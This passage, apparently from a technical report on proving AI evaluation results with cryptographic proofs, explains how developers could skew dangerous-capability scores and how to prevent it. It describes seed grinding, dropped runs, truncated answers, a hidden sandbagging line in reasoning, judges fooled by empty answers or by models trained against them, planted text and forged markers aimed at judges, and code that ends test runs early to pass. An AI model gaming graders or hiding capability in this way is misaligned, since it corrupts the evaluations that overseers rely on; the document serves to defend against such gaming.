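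Choosing seeds question by question also takes far less computation. On the 100-question test, the developer would need two attempts per question on average to get a correct answer, so about 200 answers would produce a perfect score. Trying 1,000 seeds for the whole test takes 100,000 answers, and the best score is only 66%.

The time it takes to prove an answer does little to discourage grinding, because the developer has to prove only the answers it keeps. On the GPU Solberg used, proving a text of 4,096 tokens for Qwen2.5-32B took 92.5 seconds. His server generates about 428 tokens a second for that model when it handles 32 requests at once, so in the time of one proof it could generate about 75 candidate answers of 512 tokens each, not counting the time to process the question.

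### Grinding a dangerous score down

On a test of dangerous capabilities, the developer would look for seeds that make the model fail. Suppose the model succeeds at each task 60% of the time. If the developer tries $k$ seeds per task and reports a failure whenever it finds one, a task counts as a success only if all $k$ attempts succeed. The expected score is then $0.6^k$, which is 36% with two seeds, 22% with three and 0.6% with ten.

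To report a score near 20% by falsifying answers, the developer would have to alter about 80 of them and risk detection in a spot check. If it can try three seeds on each task and keep the most favorable answer, it gets almost the same score without falsifying anything. If it must use one seed for the whole test, choosing the best of 1,000 seeds would lower the score only to about 49%, which could still be enough if the regulatory limit were 50%.

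Grinding works less well on tasks that the model almost always completes. If the model succeeds 95% of the time, trying ten seeds has a 40% chance of producing at least one failure. Scores are easiest to manipulate for models that succeed only some of the time, and evaluators would most want to tell these models apart from harmless ones.

### A number from the evaluator

One remedy is to let the evaluator supply the randomness after the developer has committed to everything else:

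1. The developer publishes commitments to the weights, the questions, the settings and the grading rule.
2. The evaluator draws a random number $N$ and sends it to the developer.
3. The software computes a seed for attempt $j$ at question $i$ as $r_{i,j}=H(N,C,i,j,x_i,\text{settings})$, where $H$ is a hash function.
4. The developer generates the answers from these seeds and proves them.

The attempt number matters when a test uses several answers per question. In Sable, the same client number, question and settings always give the same seed, so ten attempts with the same client number would produce ten identical answers. The evaluator can avoid this by deriving a different client number for each attempt from $N$, without sending thousands of separate numbers.

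If $N$ came first, the developer could keep varying any of the other ingredients until it got a seed it liked. Changing the maximum length from 1,024 to 1,025 tokens or adding a space to the system prompt would give a new seed. In Sable the commitment is also part of the hash, so changing one weight by one unit would give a new seed too, and would hardly affect the model's abilities.

For the same reason, deriving the seeds from the commitment alone does not remove the need for outside randomness. A hiding commitment contains random numbers, which the developer can change to get a new commitment and new seeds. Preparing 1,000 FlashProve commitments from scratch would take about 27 days, but changing only a few of the random numbers would presumably be much faster.

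The developer can still refuse to finish a run. Solberg notes that a server could reject requests until a client's number produces a favorable seed. Suppose a launch depends on scoring at least 60% on the 100-question test, and the true score is 50%. A single run has a 2.8% chance of passing. If the developer can abandon failing runs and ask for new numbers, it has a 51% chance of passing within 25 runs.

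Solberg suggests two defenses. Clients can count refusals for each question, or they can send their number only after the server has committed to answering. Missing answers also have to count against the developer, as wrong answers on a mathematics test and as successes on a test of dangerous capabilities.

Outsiders also have to trust the evaluator. An evaluator friendly with the developer could send a seed that the developer picked after trying many, and nobody could tell from the seed itself. An evaluator acting alone could not easily find a seed that produces the score it wants when the weights are confidential, because it could not predict the model's answers. With an open model, it could run the test privately with different seeds and choose one that produces that score.

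### Commit and reveal

The developer and the evaluator can choose the seed together, so that neither controls it. The developer picks a secret number $a$, the evaluator picks a secret number $b$, and both publish commitments to their numbers. The developer then reveals $a$, the evaluator reveals $b$, and everyone checks the numbers against the commitments and combines them into the seed.

For example, the two could add their numbers and keep the last two digits. If the developer had committed to 37 and the evaluator to 58, the result would be 95. As long as one of them picked at random, every result from 0 to 99 is equally likely, however the other chose. An outsider then only has to trust that the two did not collude.

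The order of the last two steps matters because whoever reveals last knows the result first and can refuse to reveal its number if the result is unwelcome. If the developer went last, it could compute the seed, run the whole test in private and then claim a technical failure. The evaluator has less to gain from going last because it cannot run a confidential model. But once the evaluator has revealed its number, the developer can still run the test and withhold the result, so commit and reveal needs the same rule for missing answers.

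This approach would also suit FlashProve-Next. If the developer had to commit to its server nonces before seeing the client's, it could no longer try one server nonce after another. The server nonces would still protect the model against repeated client nonces. Song's design does not include this step.

More people can contribute numbers, and the seed is fair if at least one of them is honest. But the group needs a rule for when someone doesn't reveal their number. If it leaves missing numbers out, ten colluding contributors who reveal last can choose which of their numbers to include. That gives them 1,024 possible seeds, about as many as they need to raise the 100-question score from 50% to 66%.

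### Verifiable random functions

A verifiable random function works like a hash with a secret key. The holder of the key can compute one output for each input, along with a proof that the output is correct. Others can check the proof with a public key but cannot predict outputs they have not seen. Wang and colleagues use these functions in VeriLLM to select which computers do a job and which internal values verifiers compare, so that the coordinator cannot influence the selection.

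In an evaluation, the developer would publish its public key in advance and use the function's output for question $i$ as the seed. The developer could not substitute another seed later, and nobody else would have to be online. FlashProve-Next achieves a similar result with its committed key, because the proof checks that the sampling numbers come from that key.

Keeping the seeds secret also protects the model. If a reader knows that $u_t=0.62$ gave the second of the three tokens in the earlier example, the first token's probability must be at most 0.62, and the first two together must exceed 0.62. Each token of a published answer gives another pair of limits. Zero knowledge does not prevent this leak if the seed is part of the public statement, but the developer can avoid it by keeping the random function's outputs inside the proof.

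A developer that knows the questions can manipulate the score by choosing its key in advance. It can generate 1,000 keys, run the test with each and publish the key that gives the best score, then follow every later step honestly. Changing the sampling key need not take much work. In FlashProve-Next, the developer can reuse the commitment to the weights and has to replace only the small commitment to the configuration, though the current prototype also reruns the setup proof.

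To prevent this, the function's input has to include something that nobody could know when the developer registered the key, such as the evaluator's number. The developer must also be unable to register several keys and choose among them later. With both precautions, neither party can choose the seed, because the evaluator lacks the key and the developer registered it before knowing the input.

### Public randomness beacons

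A public beacon can replace the evaluator's number, as it can for spot checks. The developer registers its commitments, and a beacon value named in advance then supplies the seeds. This suits results that many people will want to check, because they do not have to trust one evaluator's number.

The developer must not be able to choose the beacon value afterward. A beacon that publishes once a minute produces 1,440 values a day, so if the rules allowed "any value from last Tuesday", the developer could try all of them as seeds and still comply. Lim and Yong give the same warning about the challenges in spot checks.

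A developer could cheat just as effectively by registering 1,000 slightly different commitments before the beacon publishes and reporting only the best result. A date on the beacon value would not reveal this, because it does not show when the developer's commitment became final. A registry therefore has to accept only one commitment per evaluation, as with spot checks.

The methods can also be combined. If the seed is a hash of the developer's committed number, the evaluator's number and a beacon value named in advance, the developer, the evaluator and the beacon's operator would all have to collude to choose it. This does not solve the problem of discarded runs, because the developer would still be the only one who could run the test before deciding whether to publish.

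### Does greedy decoding avoid the problem?

Greedy decoding uses no random seed, so nobody can try many seeds and report only the best score. It is a sensible way to run a multiple-choice test, where the score depends on which letter the model ranks first.

But the developer can then know the exact result before it commits. If the questions are public, it can try 1,000 system prompts or conversion settings and commit to the one with the best greedy score. Part of the gain would come from luck in how near-ties between tokens are resolved, as it would if the developer chose among seeds. If the evaluator supplies the randomness after the commitment, the developer can still choose the prompt that works best on average, but it cannot know the final draws in advance.

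On floating-point servers, where the hardware can change a greedy answer, a developer could also try different server configurations as if they were seeds.

Greedy decoding also measures something different from the share of sampled answers that succeed. Suppose a model starts its answer to every dangerous request with a refusal 55% of the time and useful instructions 45% of the time, and the first token determines which. Greedy decoding always gives the refusal, so the measured rate of dangerous answers is 0%. A user who samples five answers has a 95% chance of getting the instructions at least once. On a mathematics test, a model with a 55% chance of answering each question correctly could score 100% with greedy decoding.

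Research on memorization often uses greedy decoding. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *How much more extraction risk do we find when we count near-verbatim cases?*, describe the usual test, which gives a model the start of a passage from its training data and checks whether the greedy continuation matches the rest exactly. Both parts are usually 50 tokens long. If the correct token has a probability of 45% at one position and another token has 55%, the model fails this test, even though it might reproduce the passage in nearly half of its sampled answers. Cooper and colleagues instead estimate the probability that the model produces the passage or something close to it, and find considerably more extraction risk when they count near matches.

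For questions with written answers, evaluators can therefore learn more by sampling several answers per question, using seeds that depend on a number supplied late by an outside source. The average then estimates how often the model succeeds at the committed temperature. On the 100-question test, ten answers per question would reduce the sampling standard deviation from 5 percentage points to about 1.6, but the developer would have to prove 1,000 answers instead of 100.

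## Showing that no question, answer or run was left out

Suppose a model succeeds at 120 of 200 dangerous tasks, a score of 60%. The developer proves 40 of the successes and all 80 failures, then proves each failure a second time to bring the total back to 200. The published score is then 20%, even though every proof is valid and the evaluator chose the seeds.

An evaluation is complete if the developer has left out nothing its rules require. Completeness has three levels, and each needs a different check.

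| Level | What has to be there | Check |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | The whole transcript (everything the model read and wrote on the item, including hidden reasoning and tool responses) | The proof covers every generated token and the stopping rule |
| One test | One grade for each item on a list fixed in advance | The proofs carry item numbers, which must run from 1 to $n$ without gaps or repeats |
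| All runs | A public entry for every run of the test | The developer registers each run beforehand and reports by a deadline |

### Answers cut short

A developer can make a dangerous answer look harmless by publishing only its opening. If a model writes 150 tokens of general safety advice and then 250 tokens of harmful instructions, the first 150 tokens are genuine output of the committed weights. Solberg points out that FlashProve's optional setting for whole replies would accept them as a shorter reply. Proving each of the 150 tokens separately, as FlashProve does by default, would not reveal the cut either, unless the auditor also demanded a proof that the model ranked a stop token first after the 150th.

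Sable's stopping rule does expose it. Let $\Sigma$ be the set of stop tokens and $G_{\max}$ the maximum length. An answer $y_1,\dots,y_G$ is valid only if

$$y_t\notin\Sigma\ \text{ for all } t<G,\qquad\text{and}\qquad y_G\in\Sigma\ \text{ or }\ G=G_{\max}.$$

If the maximum is 512 tokens, the 150-token opening fails because it neither ends in a stop token nor reaches the maximum. The condition on earlier tokens prevents the developer from generating more text after the model has finished and adding it to the answer.

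The developer could still limit answers to 150 tokens, or make the line break a stop token so that every answer ends after one line. Readers can see both choices in the settings, which the developer fixes in advance in a committed evaluation. Even a limit chosen in good faith can cut off answers, so the developer should report how many reached it. If 60 of 200 answers to dangerous questions reached the limit, the score is weak evidence of what the model would have written next.

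Services also let users stop an answer at a chosen string of characters, which may begin in one token and end in another. In FlashProve-Next, Song defines the stopping point as the first place in the text where any such string is complete. The current software can prove that an answer ended correctly at an ordinary stop token or length limit, but it excludes requests with custom stop strings.

An answer can also be empty. Song allows this in three cases: the length limit is zero, the client cancelled before the first token, or an outside classifier blocked the request before the model ran. The last case matters most for dangerous questions. The classifier is a separate model that the first version of FlashProve-Next does not cover. A developer could therefore attribute 80 empty answers to the classifier without having to prove that it blocked those requests. An evaluation of the model alone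 should run without the classifier. If the evaluation covers the whole product, the developer should commit to the classifier and prove its decisions as well.

### Reasoning that stays hidden

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a developer may want to keep it from competitors who could train on it. A proof cannot skip the reasoning, because every token of the answer depends on the text before it. Sable's verifier needs the full text, so the developer would have to hand the reasoning over. A zero-knowledge system can keep it hidden. Suppose the model writes 900 tokens of reasoning, a 40-token answer and a stop token:

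1. The developer commits to the whole text, including the prompt and all 941 generated tokens.
2. The proof shows that the text starts with the evaluator's question and the committed system prompt.
3. It shows that every generated token follows from the text before it, under the committed weights and sampling rule.
4. It shows that the stopping rule ended the text at the 941st token.
5. It shows that the published answer is exactly the part of the text that users are meant to see.

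FlashProve-Next numbers the generated tokens in a single series across the reasoning, the visible answer, tool requests and refusals. The series includes tokens that a stop string removed from the visible text.

Without step 3, the developer could write part of the reasoning itself. A hidden line such as "I should pretend not to know any chemistry" would lower the score, and the rest of the answer would still be what the model generates after that line. An inserted line of ten tokens makes up about 1% of the 941 tokens, so FlashProve-Next's 51 random token checks would miss it 58% of the time. To rule out such a line, the developer has to prove every token.

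The grading rule should state whether the grader reads the hidden reasoning. A model might work out a complete synthesis route in its reasoning and then refuse to give it in the answer. It would score zero on that task if the grader read only the answer, though anyone with access to the reasoning could read the route. A grader that runs inside the proof can read the reasoning without revealing it to outsiders. Some services use another model to summarize the reasoning for users, and Song would require a separate commitment for that model.

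If a test item is a conversation, the developer could also leave out a turn, or go back and try a turn again. FlashProve-Next gives each turn a public fingerprint computed from the previous fingerprint, the new request, the response and the hidden history. An auditor who checks the turns in order would notice a missing one. However, the developer could return to the third turn and produce a different fourth one, and both versions would be valid continuations. The auditor can detect this only by keeping the latest fingerprint it has verified.

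### Every item on the list

The verifier has to check the proofs against a numbered list of questions that someone committed to before the run. Each proof includes its item number, and the verifier confirms that its question matches the one at that position on the list. In the opening example, the developer submitted the required 200 proofs, so counting them would not reveal the problem. Checking them against the list would reveal the repeated failures as duplicates and the 80 unproved successes as gaps.

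Some items will have no proved answer, and the rules have to say in advance how to count them. If the developer proves $k$ successes on a test of $n$ items and $m$ items have no result, the full score $s$ satisfies

$$\frac{k}{n}\;\le\; s\;\le\;\frac{k+m}{n}.$$

With 30 successes and ten missing results out of 200, the score is between 15% and 20%. Missing results count against the developer, so the developer has to report 20% on a dangerous-capability test and 15% on a mathematics test.

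Several events can leave an item without a result, or appear to:

- **Refusals.** When the model writes that it cannot help, that is an ordinary answer, and the developer can prove it and have it graded. When the server declines to run the question, there is no answer, and the item counts as missing.
- **Timeouts.** A proof does not record how long the original run took, so the verifier cannot check a claim that time ran out. A limit on the number of tokens serves the same purpose, and a proof can cover it.
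- **Numerical failures.** Sable's integer model is undefined on inputs that push an internal number out of its permitted range, and an honest prover has to give up on them. For an open model, Solberg notes, the client can rerun the computation and confirm the failure. Nobody outside the company can do this for a confidential model, so the item has to count as missing.

### Adding up the grades

The simplest way to publish the result is in a table with one row per item, giving the item number, the grade and the proof. Anyone can check the proofs, confirm that no number is missing and add up the grades. Readers can also exclude a question that later turns out to have a wrong answer key. The main drawbacks are that the table reveals the grade on every item and that readers have to check every proof. Checking 2,000 proofs at Sable's fastest time of 19 seconds each would take a single processor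 core more than ten hours.

Recursion replaces the table with a single proof. Checking a proof is itself a computation, so a prover can prove that it carried out the check and that the check succeeded. To combine the results of a test, the prover works in pairs:

1. The proof for item $i$ covers the range from $i$ to $i$ and states the grade $g_i$ as its sum.
2. A combining proof shows that the prover has two valid proofs for neighbouring ranges, with the same model commitment, question list and settings. It states the joined range and the total of the two sums.
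3. The prover repeats this until one proof covers the range from 1 to $n$. The verifier checks this proof and divides its sum by $n$.

Suppose four items have grades 1, 0, 1 and 1. One combining proof covers items 1 and 2 with a sum of 1, and another covers items 3 and 4 with a sum of 2. A third joins these two and covers all four items with a sum of 3, so the score is 75%. A developer who left out item 3 could not join the range 1–2 to item 4, because they are not adjacent. A test of 200 items needs 199 combining proofs. If all the proofs are zero-knowledge, the final one can hide the individual grades.

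*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) builds an inference system that combines proofs recursively and needs no trusted setup. Sable does not have recursion yet. Solberg has reduced the hashing in its verifier from 17.8 million to 4.2 million steps for a text of 4,096 tokens. At 2.8 microseconds to prove the constraints for each step, the hashing for one item of that length would take about 12 seconds to prove, not counting the rest of the verifier's work.

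Sable can already prove several questions together in one batch, but the questions must all have the same number of tokens, and so must the answers. That could work for multiple-choice questions of equal length. Written answers usually differ in length, so they would rarely fit into the same batch.

### Runs that nobody hears about

A developer can prove every answer in a run and still mislead by running the whole test many times and publishing only one run. Singh and colleagues (2025), whom Trask and colleagues cite, documented this kind of selection at the laboratory that published only the best of its 27 Chatbot Arena variants.

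The best of many scores is partly luck. Suppose a developer tests 27 variants on 100 questions. Their true scores average 50% with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and random sampling adds an error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The best measured score will be about 62% on average, but that variant's true score will be only about 53%. Running that variant again with new seeds would remove most of the exaggeration. On a dangerous-capability test, the developer would publish the lowest score instead, which would be about 38% for a variant whose true score is about 47%.

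Advance registration makes such choices visible:

1. Before a run, the developer registers the commitments to the model, questions, settings and grading rule with an independent registry.
2. The registry gives the session the next number and publishes the entry, together with a hash of the previous entry. Deleting or changing an old entry would break this chain of hashes.
3. The evaluator then sends the random number for the seeds, and the registry sets a deadline.
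4. If no proved score arrives by the deadline, the registry records the session as failed.

Without a deadline, the developer could leave every unfavorable session marked as unfinished. Technical failures need no exemption, because an integer model gives the same answers when rerun with the same seeds. After a crash, the developer can restart the session under the same number.

The registry's operator also has to know who is registering. Otherwise, a developer could register 27 variants of one model under 27 names, since commitments that hide their contents would make the variants look unrelated. The operator could cheat by showing different lists to different readers, but readers can guard against this by keeping copies of the latest entry and comparing them with each other.

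Registration shows how many sessions a developer opened, but not how many tests it ran without registering. Suppose one company trains a single model, registers it and proves its score. Another trains 27 models, tests them in private, deletes the records and registers the best one. If that model has the same weights as the first company's, both companies can send the same commitments and proofs, so any cryptographic check that accepts the first company must also accept the second.

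Evaluators can prevent private runs of the actual test by keeping its questions secret until the developer has registered a model variant. This is more practical than requiring developers to register every internal test, since they test new versions throughout training. But the developer sees the questions during the first session, so the evaluator needs new ones for the next. The developer can also practice on similar questions and register the variant that did worst on them.

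The hardware enclaves that Trask and colleagues tested keep the questions secret from the developer even during the run. Code runs there only when both sides approve it, so the evaluator knows about every run. Whichever side hosts the enclave can still switch it off, so an interrupted session has to count as a run too.

To detect private tests on other questions, someone would have to monitor the developer's computers. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes using network taps to record evidence of what AI hardware computes, and checking random samples of the committed records. The evidence could identify each pass of a text through a model, so it could in principle reveal an unregistered test. But such a test needs little computation. At the speed of Solberg's server for Qwen2.5-32B, one GPU could generate 2,000 answers of 500 tokens in about 39 minutes.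 The taps would have to cover every machine on which the developer could run the model, including rented ones.

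## Grading open-ended answers

Once the developer has proved every answer, a grader must still grade each one. Outsiders can often do this themselves if they can read the answers. If the answers stay hidden, the proof must also cover the grading, which is much harder for some graders than others. Comparing a letter with an answer key takes a few constraints, while running a program can take millions of steps. If a language model judges the answers, the proof must cover that second model too. A human grader's reasoning cannot be included in a proof.

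### Exact matches and numbers

For a multiple-choice question, the answer and the key enter the proof as numbers, and two constraints turn their difference into a grade of 1 or 0. For longer answers, the grading program usually looks for a phrase such as "The answer is" and compares what follows with the key. Inside a proof, the developer points to the phrase, and constraints check the characters there and check that the phrase doesn't occur again later. Otherwise, if the model wrote "The answer is 12" and then corrected itself with "The answer is 15", the developer could choose which one to grade.

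A numeric grader accepts any answer within a stated distance of the key. Suppose the key is 9.81 and the answer may be off by 0.02. To mark an answer correct, the developer writes it in hundredths, subtracts 979, and proves that the result is a whole number from 0 to 4. An answer of 9.82 gives 3 and passes, while 9.84 gives 5 and fails. To mark an answer wrong, the developer has to prove that the result lies outside this range. Without this second proof, the developer could fail correct answers on a dangerous-capability test.

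These rules are easy to prove, but they misgrade some answers. *CompassVerifier* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) collected more than 1.3 million responses from over 50 models and built a benchmark from those that were hard to grade. Pattern matching can extract the wrong part of a response. Tools that test whether two formulas are equal will accept an unsimplified expression even if the question asked for a simplified one. About 7% of the benchmark's test items are neither right nor wrong, because the question or its answer key was faulty, the output broke off, or the model refused to answer. The committed grading rule has to state in advance how such items count.

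### Running code against tests

For a programming task, the grader runs the model's code against a set of tests. Nobody can write special constraints for every program a model might produce, so the developer would use a general-purpose proving machine such as SP1, which imitates a simple processor. Its trace lists the processor's state after each instruction, and the same constraints check every step of any program.

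The proof then covers the committed answer, the compiler or interpreter, the tests, a limit on the number of instructions, and the grade. The limit replaces the usual timeout, so code that loops forever fails after, say, a billion instructions. According to Dalal, Succinct designed SP1 to give small proofs of large computations. The proof also has to be zero-knowledge to keep the model's code secret, and Succinct's VEIL compiler can add that property. Neither Sable nor FlashProve includes a step for running code.

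An evaluator can keep the tests secret until the developer has committed to the answers, so that nobody can fit the code to the tests. Even then, code can pass without solving the task, for example by ending the test run early and reporting success. The proof would still be valid, because the test run did end that way. The grading program should therefore record the results where the model's code cannot access them.

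### When a judge needs a proof

Essays and laboratory instructions have no single correct wording. Evaluators often give such answers to a judge, which reads the question, the answer and a rubric (a written list of requirements) and returns a verdict. Whether the verdict needs a proof depends mainly on whether outsiders may read the answers.

| | Outsiders may read the answers | The answers stay hidden |
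|---|---|---|
| The judge's weights are open | Anyone can rerun the judge, so no proof is needed | The developer runs the judge inside a zero-knowledge proof |
| The judge's weights are confidential | The judge's owner commits to the weights and proves each verdict | Whoever makes the proof needs both the judge and the answers |

Two people who rerun an open judge will get the same verdict only if their arithmetic matches exactly, so the evaluator should publish an integer version of the judge. Sable suits this case well because anyone can recompute its commitment from the open weights. A reader without a GPU can check a proof instead of rerunning the judge. Checking the proof took Solberg 19 to 56 seconds on one processor core.

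If the answers are dangerous or commercially sensitive, the developer needs a zero-knowledge system instead, which keeps the answers hidden while the judge grades them.

The hardest case is a confidential judge that belongs to somebody else. Neither party can grade the answers alone, because the developer doesn't have the judge and the judge's owner isn't allowed to see the answers. They could load the judge and the answers into an enclave, or the developer could show the answers to the owner under a confidentiality agreement and let the owner prove the verdicts.

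### What the commitments have to fix

Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, describe a judge as a function of its weights, the texts it grades and its context, often followed by a program that processes the output. A developer that could change any of these after seeing the answers could change the score. Before the run, the commitments therefore have to fix:

- the judge's weights, in the exact integer form that the proof uses, since a company can update the model behind a product name;
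- the judge's prompt, including the rubric, any worked examples and, if the judge compares two answers, their order, which can affect the verdict;
- the sampling rule, with seeds from an outside source unless the judge uses greedy decoding, because the developer could otherwise grind the verdicts instead of the answers;
- the program that reads the verdict, including what it does with an output such as "Mostly yes".

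*VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest so far to proving a judge's output. It proves the output of reward models, which read a question and an answer and return a number instead of a written verdict. Reward models don't sample, so they need no seed. The prototype handles models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and takes 50 to 206 seconds per proved score. Auditors who check the proofs see some values computed from the weights, so a confidential judge would need a version that hides these values.

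The integer version of a judge can disagree with the original. Liao and colleagues compared the two on 200 pairs of answers in each of twelve settings. The two versions chose the same answer in 93.5% to 99% of pairs, depending on the setting, and agreement was generally lowest for the longest texts, at 1,024 tokens. The original judge's accuracy therefore doesn't automatically apply to the integer version used in the proof, which needs its own measurement.

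### Joining the answer to its grade

A commitment to each answer connects the tested model's proof with the judge's. Let $J$ be the judge's weights, $k_i$ the rubric or reference answer, and $r'_i$ the judge's seed. The developer proves that

$$y_i=\mathsf{Gen}(W,x_i,r_i),\qquad D_i=\mathsf{Commit}(y_i),$$

$$v_i=\mathsf{Gen}\bigl(J,\mathsf{Prompt}(x_i,k_i,y_i),r'_i\bigr),\qquad g_i=\mathsf{Read}(v_i).$$

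In practice this takes four steps:

1. The developer publishes $D_i$, a hiding commitment to the answer.
2. An answer proof shows that the tested model wrote the text in $D_i$.
3. A grading proof shows that the judge read the text in $D_i$ and returned a verdict $v_i$ that counts as the grade $g_i$.
4. The verifier checks that both proofs contain the same $D_i$, question and item number.

Since nobody can open $D_i$ to two different texts, the developer cannot generate a dangerous answer and have the judge grade a harmless one.

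The check in step 4 is easy to overlook. Liao and colleagues built a generic inference proof for two small models. The proof still passed when they changed the attached request identifier, model commitment, numerical configuration, verifier's identifier or order of proof steps, and when they reused an old result. The proved statement included none of these details. A small version of their own system, which includes them, rejected every change.

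The prototype does not yet prove that the judge scored the answer named in the request. The request identifier depends on a hash of the answer, but the proof starts from the numbers that the judge's first layer receives, so a dishonest provider could name one answer and score another. To prevent this, the proof must also cover the conversion of the text into the judge's tokens, which usually differ from the tested model's.

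The answer must also stay separate from the judge's instructions. Otherwise, a tested model could write the marker that ends a message, then add an instruction to give full marks. In Song's design, the software converts each part of the input into tokens separately and allows such markers only where the template puts them. This prevents an answer from forging a marker, but the judge might still follow an instruction written in plain words.

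### Human graders

A proof can include a human grader's signature. The grader receives the answer, checks it against $D_i$, and signs a record containing the commitment, the item number, the rubric and the grade. The final proof shows that the score is the average of correctly signed grades, one per item. Outsiders still have to trust that the graders are competent and independent.

People already grade sensitive answers in private. In the enclave test by Trask and colleagues, staff of the nonprofit evaluator AVERI decrypted and graded a Google model's answers to secret prompts about hazards. Such work is slow, and even careful graders sometimes disagree. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026), two groups independently judged whether each of 2,458 model outputs met one requirement. They agreed on 90.4% of the outputs. The annotation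 took about 500 hours, or 12 minutes per item.

### How often judges are wrong

A valid proof of a verdict is not evidence that the verdict is right, and Liao and colleagues do not claim otherwise. After settling the disagreements in their human labels, Peng and colleagues used the labels to test 18 language models as judges. Their benchmark, RuVerBench, contains research reports and records of coding work by AI agents. In one coding item, the judge had to decide whether the assistant had avoided revealing its hidden instructions. The assistant had rightly refused to disclose a secret key but mentioned the hidden rule in its refusal. The judge passed the response, but the human graders did not.

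The scores below are balanced accuracies. Each is the average of sensitivity (the share of met requirements that the judge marks as met) and specificity (the share of unmet requirements that it marks as unmet), so random guessing scores 50%.

| Judge | Research reports | Coding work |
|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 94.5% | 90.5% |
| Gemini-3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
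| Kimi K2.6, open weights | 92.2% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, open weights | 89.8% | 74.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, open weights | 51.6% | 61.7% |

The best judges are about as accurate as the human reference, but other judges are easier for developers to prove. Qwen3.5-27B is close in size to the models that Sable handles, but it did much worse on coding work. The coding records also averaged 49,400 tokens, three times the longest text that Solberg proved. The research reports averaged 7,100 tokens. Sable could handle that length, but it is far beyond FlashProve's default limit of 1,024.

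Some judges accept answers with no content. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report discovering this while training a model with rewards from a judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The model began to write only short openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge kept accepting them as correct.

They then gave ten such responses, including a blank space and a colon, to a range of judges on five sets of questions. Each judge saw the question and the reference answer and decided whether the response matched. On a set of questions from many subjects, LLaMA3-70B accepted the empty responses 66.2% of the time on average, and Qwen2.5-72B 51.4%. The rate was 10.4% for GPT-4o and 0.7% for Claude 4. Larger judges were not always more reliable, since the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 accepted only 9.0%.

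Zhao and colleagues solved this particular problem by retraining. They took the opening sentences of 20,000 model answers, labeled them as wrong, and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The resulting judges accepted almost none of the ten empty responses, which had not appeared in the training data. The smaller judge still agreed closely with human graders on 500 ordinary answers.

The survey by Al Masoud and colleagues covers deliberate attacks as well. They selected 45 of 863 publications for detailed review and conclude that judges have significant vulnerabilities. In one attack, text planted in an answer makes the judge prefer that answer to competing ones.

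### Correcting a score for known errors

If an evaluator knows how often a judge makes each kind of mistake, it can correct the average score. Let $p$ be the true share of dangerous answers, $q$ the share that the judge flags, and $\text{sens}$ and $\text{spec}$ its sensitivity and specificity. The judge flags most of the dangerous answers and, by mistake, a few of the others:

$$q=p\cdot\text{sens}+(1-p)(1-\text{spec}).$$

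Solving for $p$ gives

$$p=\frac{q+\text{spec}-1}{\text{sens}+\text{spec}-1}.$$

Suppose the sensitivity is 0.9, the specificity is 0.95, and the judge flags 8% of the answers. Then

$$p=\frac{0.08+0.95-1}{0.9+0.95-1}=\frac{0.03}{0.85}\approx 3.5\%.$$

Out of 1,000 answers, about 35 are dangerous, and the judge flags 32 of them. It also flags 48 of the 965 harmless ones, so more than half of its 80 flags are false alarms. When the judge flags a large share of answers, the correction raises the estimate instead of lowering it. If the same judge flags 60% of answers, about 65% are actually dangerous, because the dangerous answers it misses outnumber the harmless ones it flags.

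The corrected share is very sensitive to errors in the specificity. If the evaluator estimated the specificity of 0.95 from 200 harmless answers, the true value could plausibly lie between 0.92 and 0.98, and the corrected share would range from 0% to 6.8%. With 5,000 harmless answers, that range narrows to about 2.8% to 4.2%.

The developer can easily include this formula in the proof, but the two error rates have to come from answers that people have labeled. The correction also assumes that the judge makes mistakes as often on the tested model's answers as on the labeled ones, which may be false if the developer has trained the model to score well with the judge.

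### Answers written for the judge

Committing to a judge in advance prevents the developer from switching to a more lenient one. But if the developer knows which judge will be used, it can train the tested model to get favorable verdicts from that judge. Zhao and colleagues' failed training run shows that training can have this effect even by accident. On a dangerous-capability test, the developer would reward answers that the judge considers harmless, whether or not they are.

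Suppose 40% of a model's answers are dangerous, and training has reduced the judge's sensitivity on them from 0.9 to 0.3. The judge flags 15% of all answers. An evaluator who still assumes a sensitivity of 0.9 would adjust this to an estimate of 12%, less than a third of the true figure. All the proofs would be valid, and if the answers stay hidden, no outsider could notice the problem by reading the answers.

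Using several judges helps if they make different mistakes. A majority of three independent judges, each with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.95, would have a sensitivity of 0.97 and a specificity of 0.99. But real judges are not independent. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-72B and LLaMA3-70B accepted the answer "Solution" about 69% and 70% of the time on the same questions, although different companies trained them. Repeated votes by one judge are even less of a safeguard. Peng and colleagues found that voting makes ordinary verdicts more accurate, with diminishing returns. But Zhao and colleagues found that it does not reliably stop empty answers from passing, since a judge with a consistent weakness will usually repeat its mistake.

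The evaluator could instead flag an answer if any of the three judges does. The developer would then have to fool all of them, but independent judges with these error rates would flag 14% of harmless answers by mistake.

As another defense, the evaluator can choose the judge after the developer has committed to the answers. Suppose the evaluator registers ten judges and the developer has learned to fool three of them. If a random number drawn after the commitment assigns a judge to each answer separately, only about 30% of the answers go to one of those three. In the example with 40% dangerous answers, the corrected score would be about 32% instead of 12%.

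The evaluator can also prepare a secret judge and publish only a hiding commitment to it. After the developer has committed to the answers, the evaluator hands over the judge, and the developer runs it inside the proof. The commitment prevents the evaluator from substituting a harsher judge later. Each secret judge can be used only once, because the developer then has its weights and can train the next model against it.

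Human spot checks measure the judge's errors on the same answers that determine the evaluation's result. In the example, the judge leaves 850 of 1,000 answers unflagged, and 280 of those are dangerous. If people read 30 of the unflagged answers at random, they should find about ten dangerous ones, and the chance of finding none is about five in a million. The readers need to see only these 30 answers, and they can check each against its commitment $D_i$. The random selection has to come after the developer publishes all the commitments.

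## Tools and outside data in tests of agents

An agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps using tools such as a command line, a database or a web browser. Its transcript alternates between the model's text and the tools' responses. The developer can prove that the model produced its text, but the proof does not verify the tool responses.

Let $h_0$ be the task. At step $j$ the model writes $y_j$, a tool returns $t_j$, and the software adds both to the end of the text:

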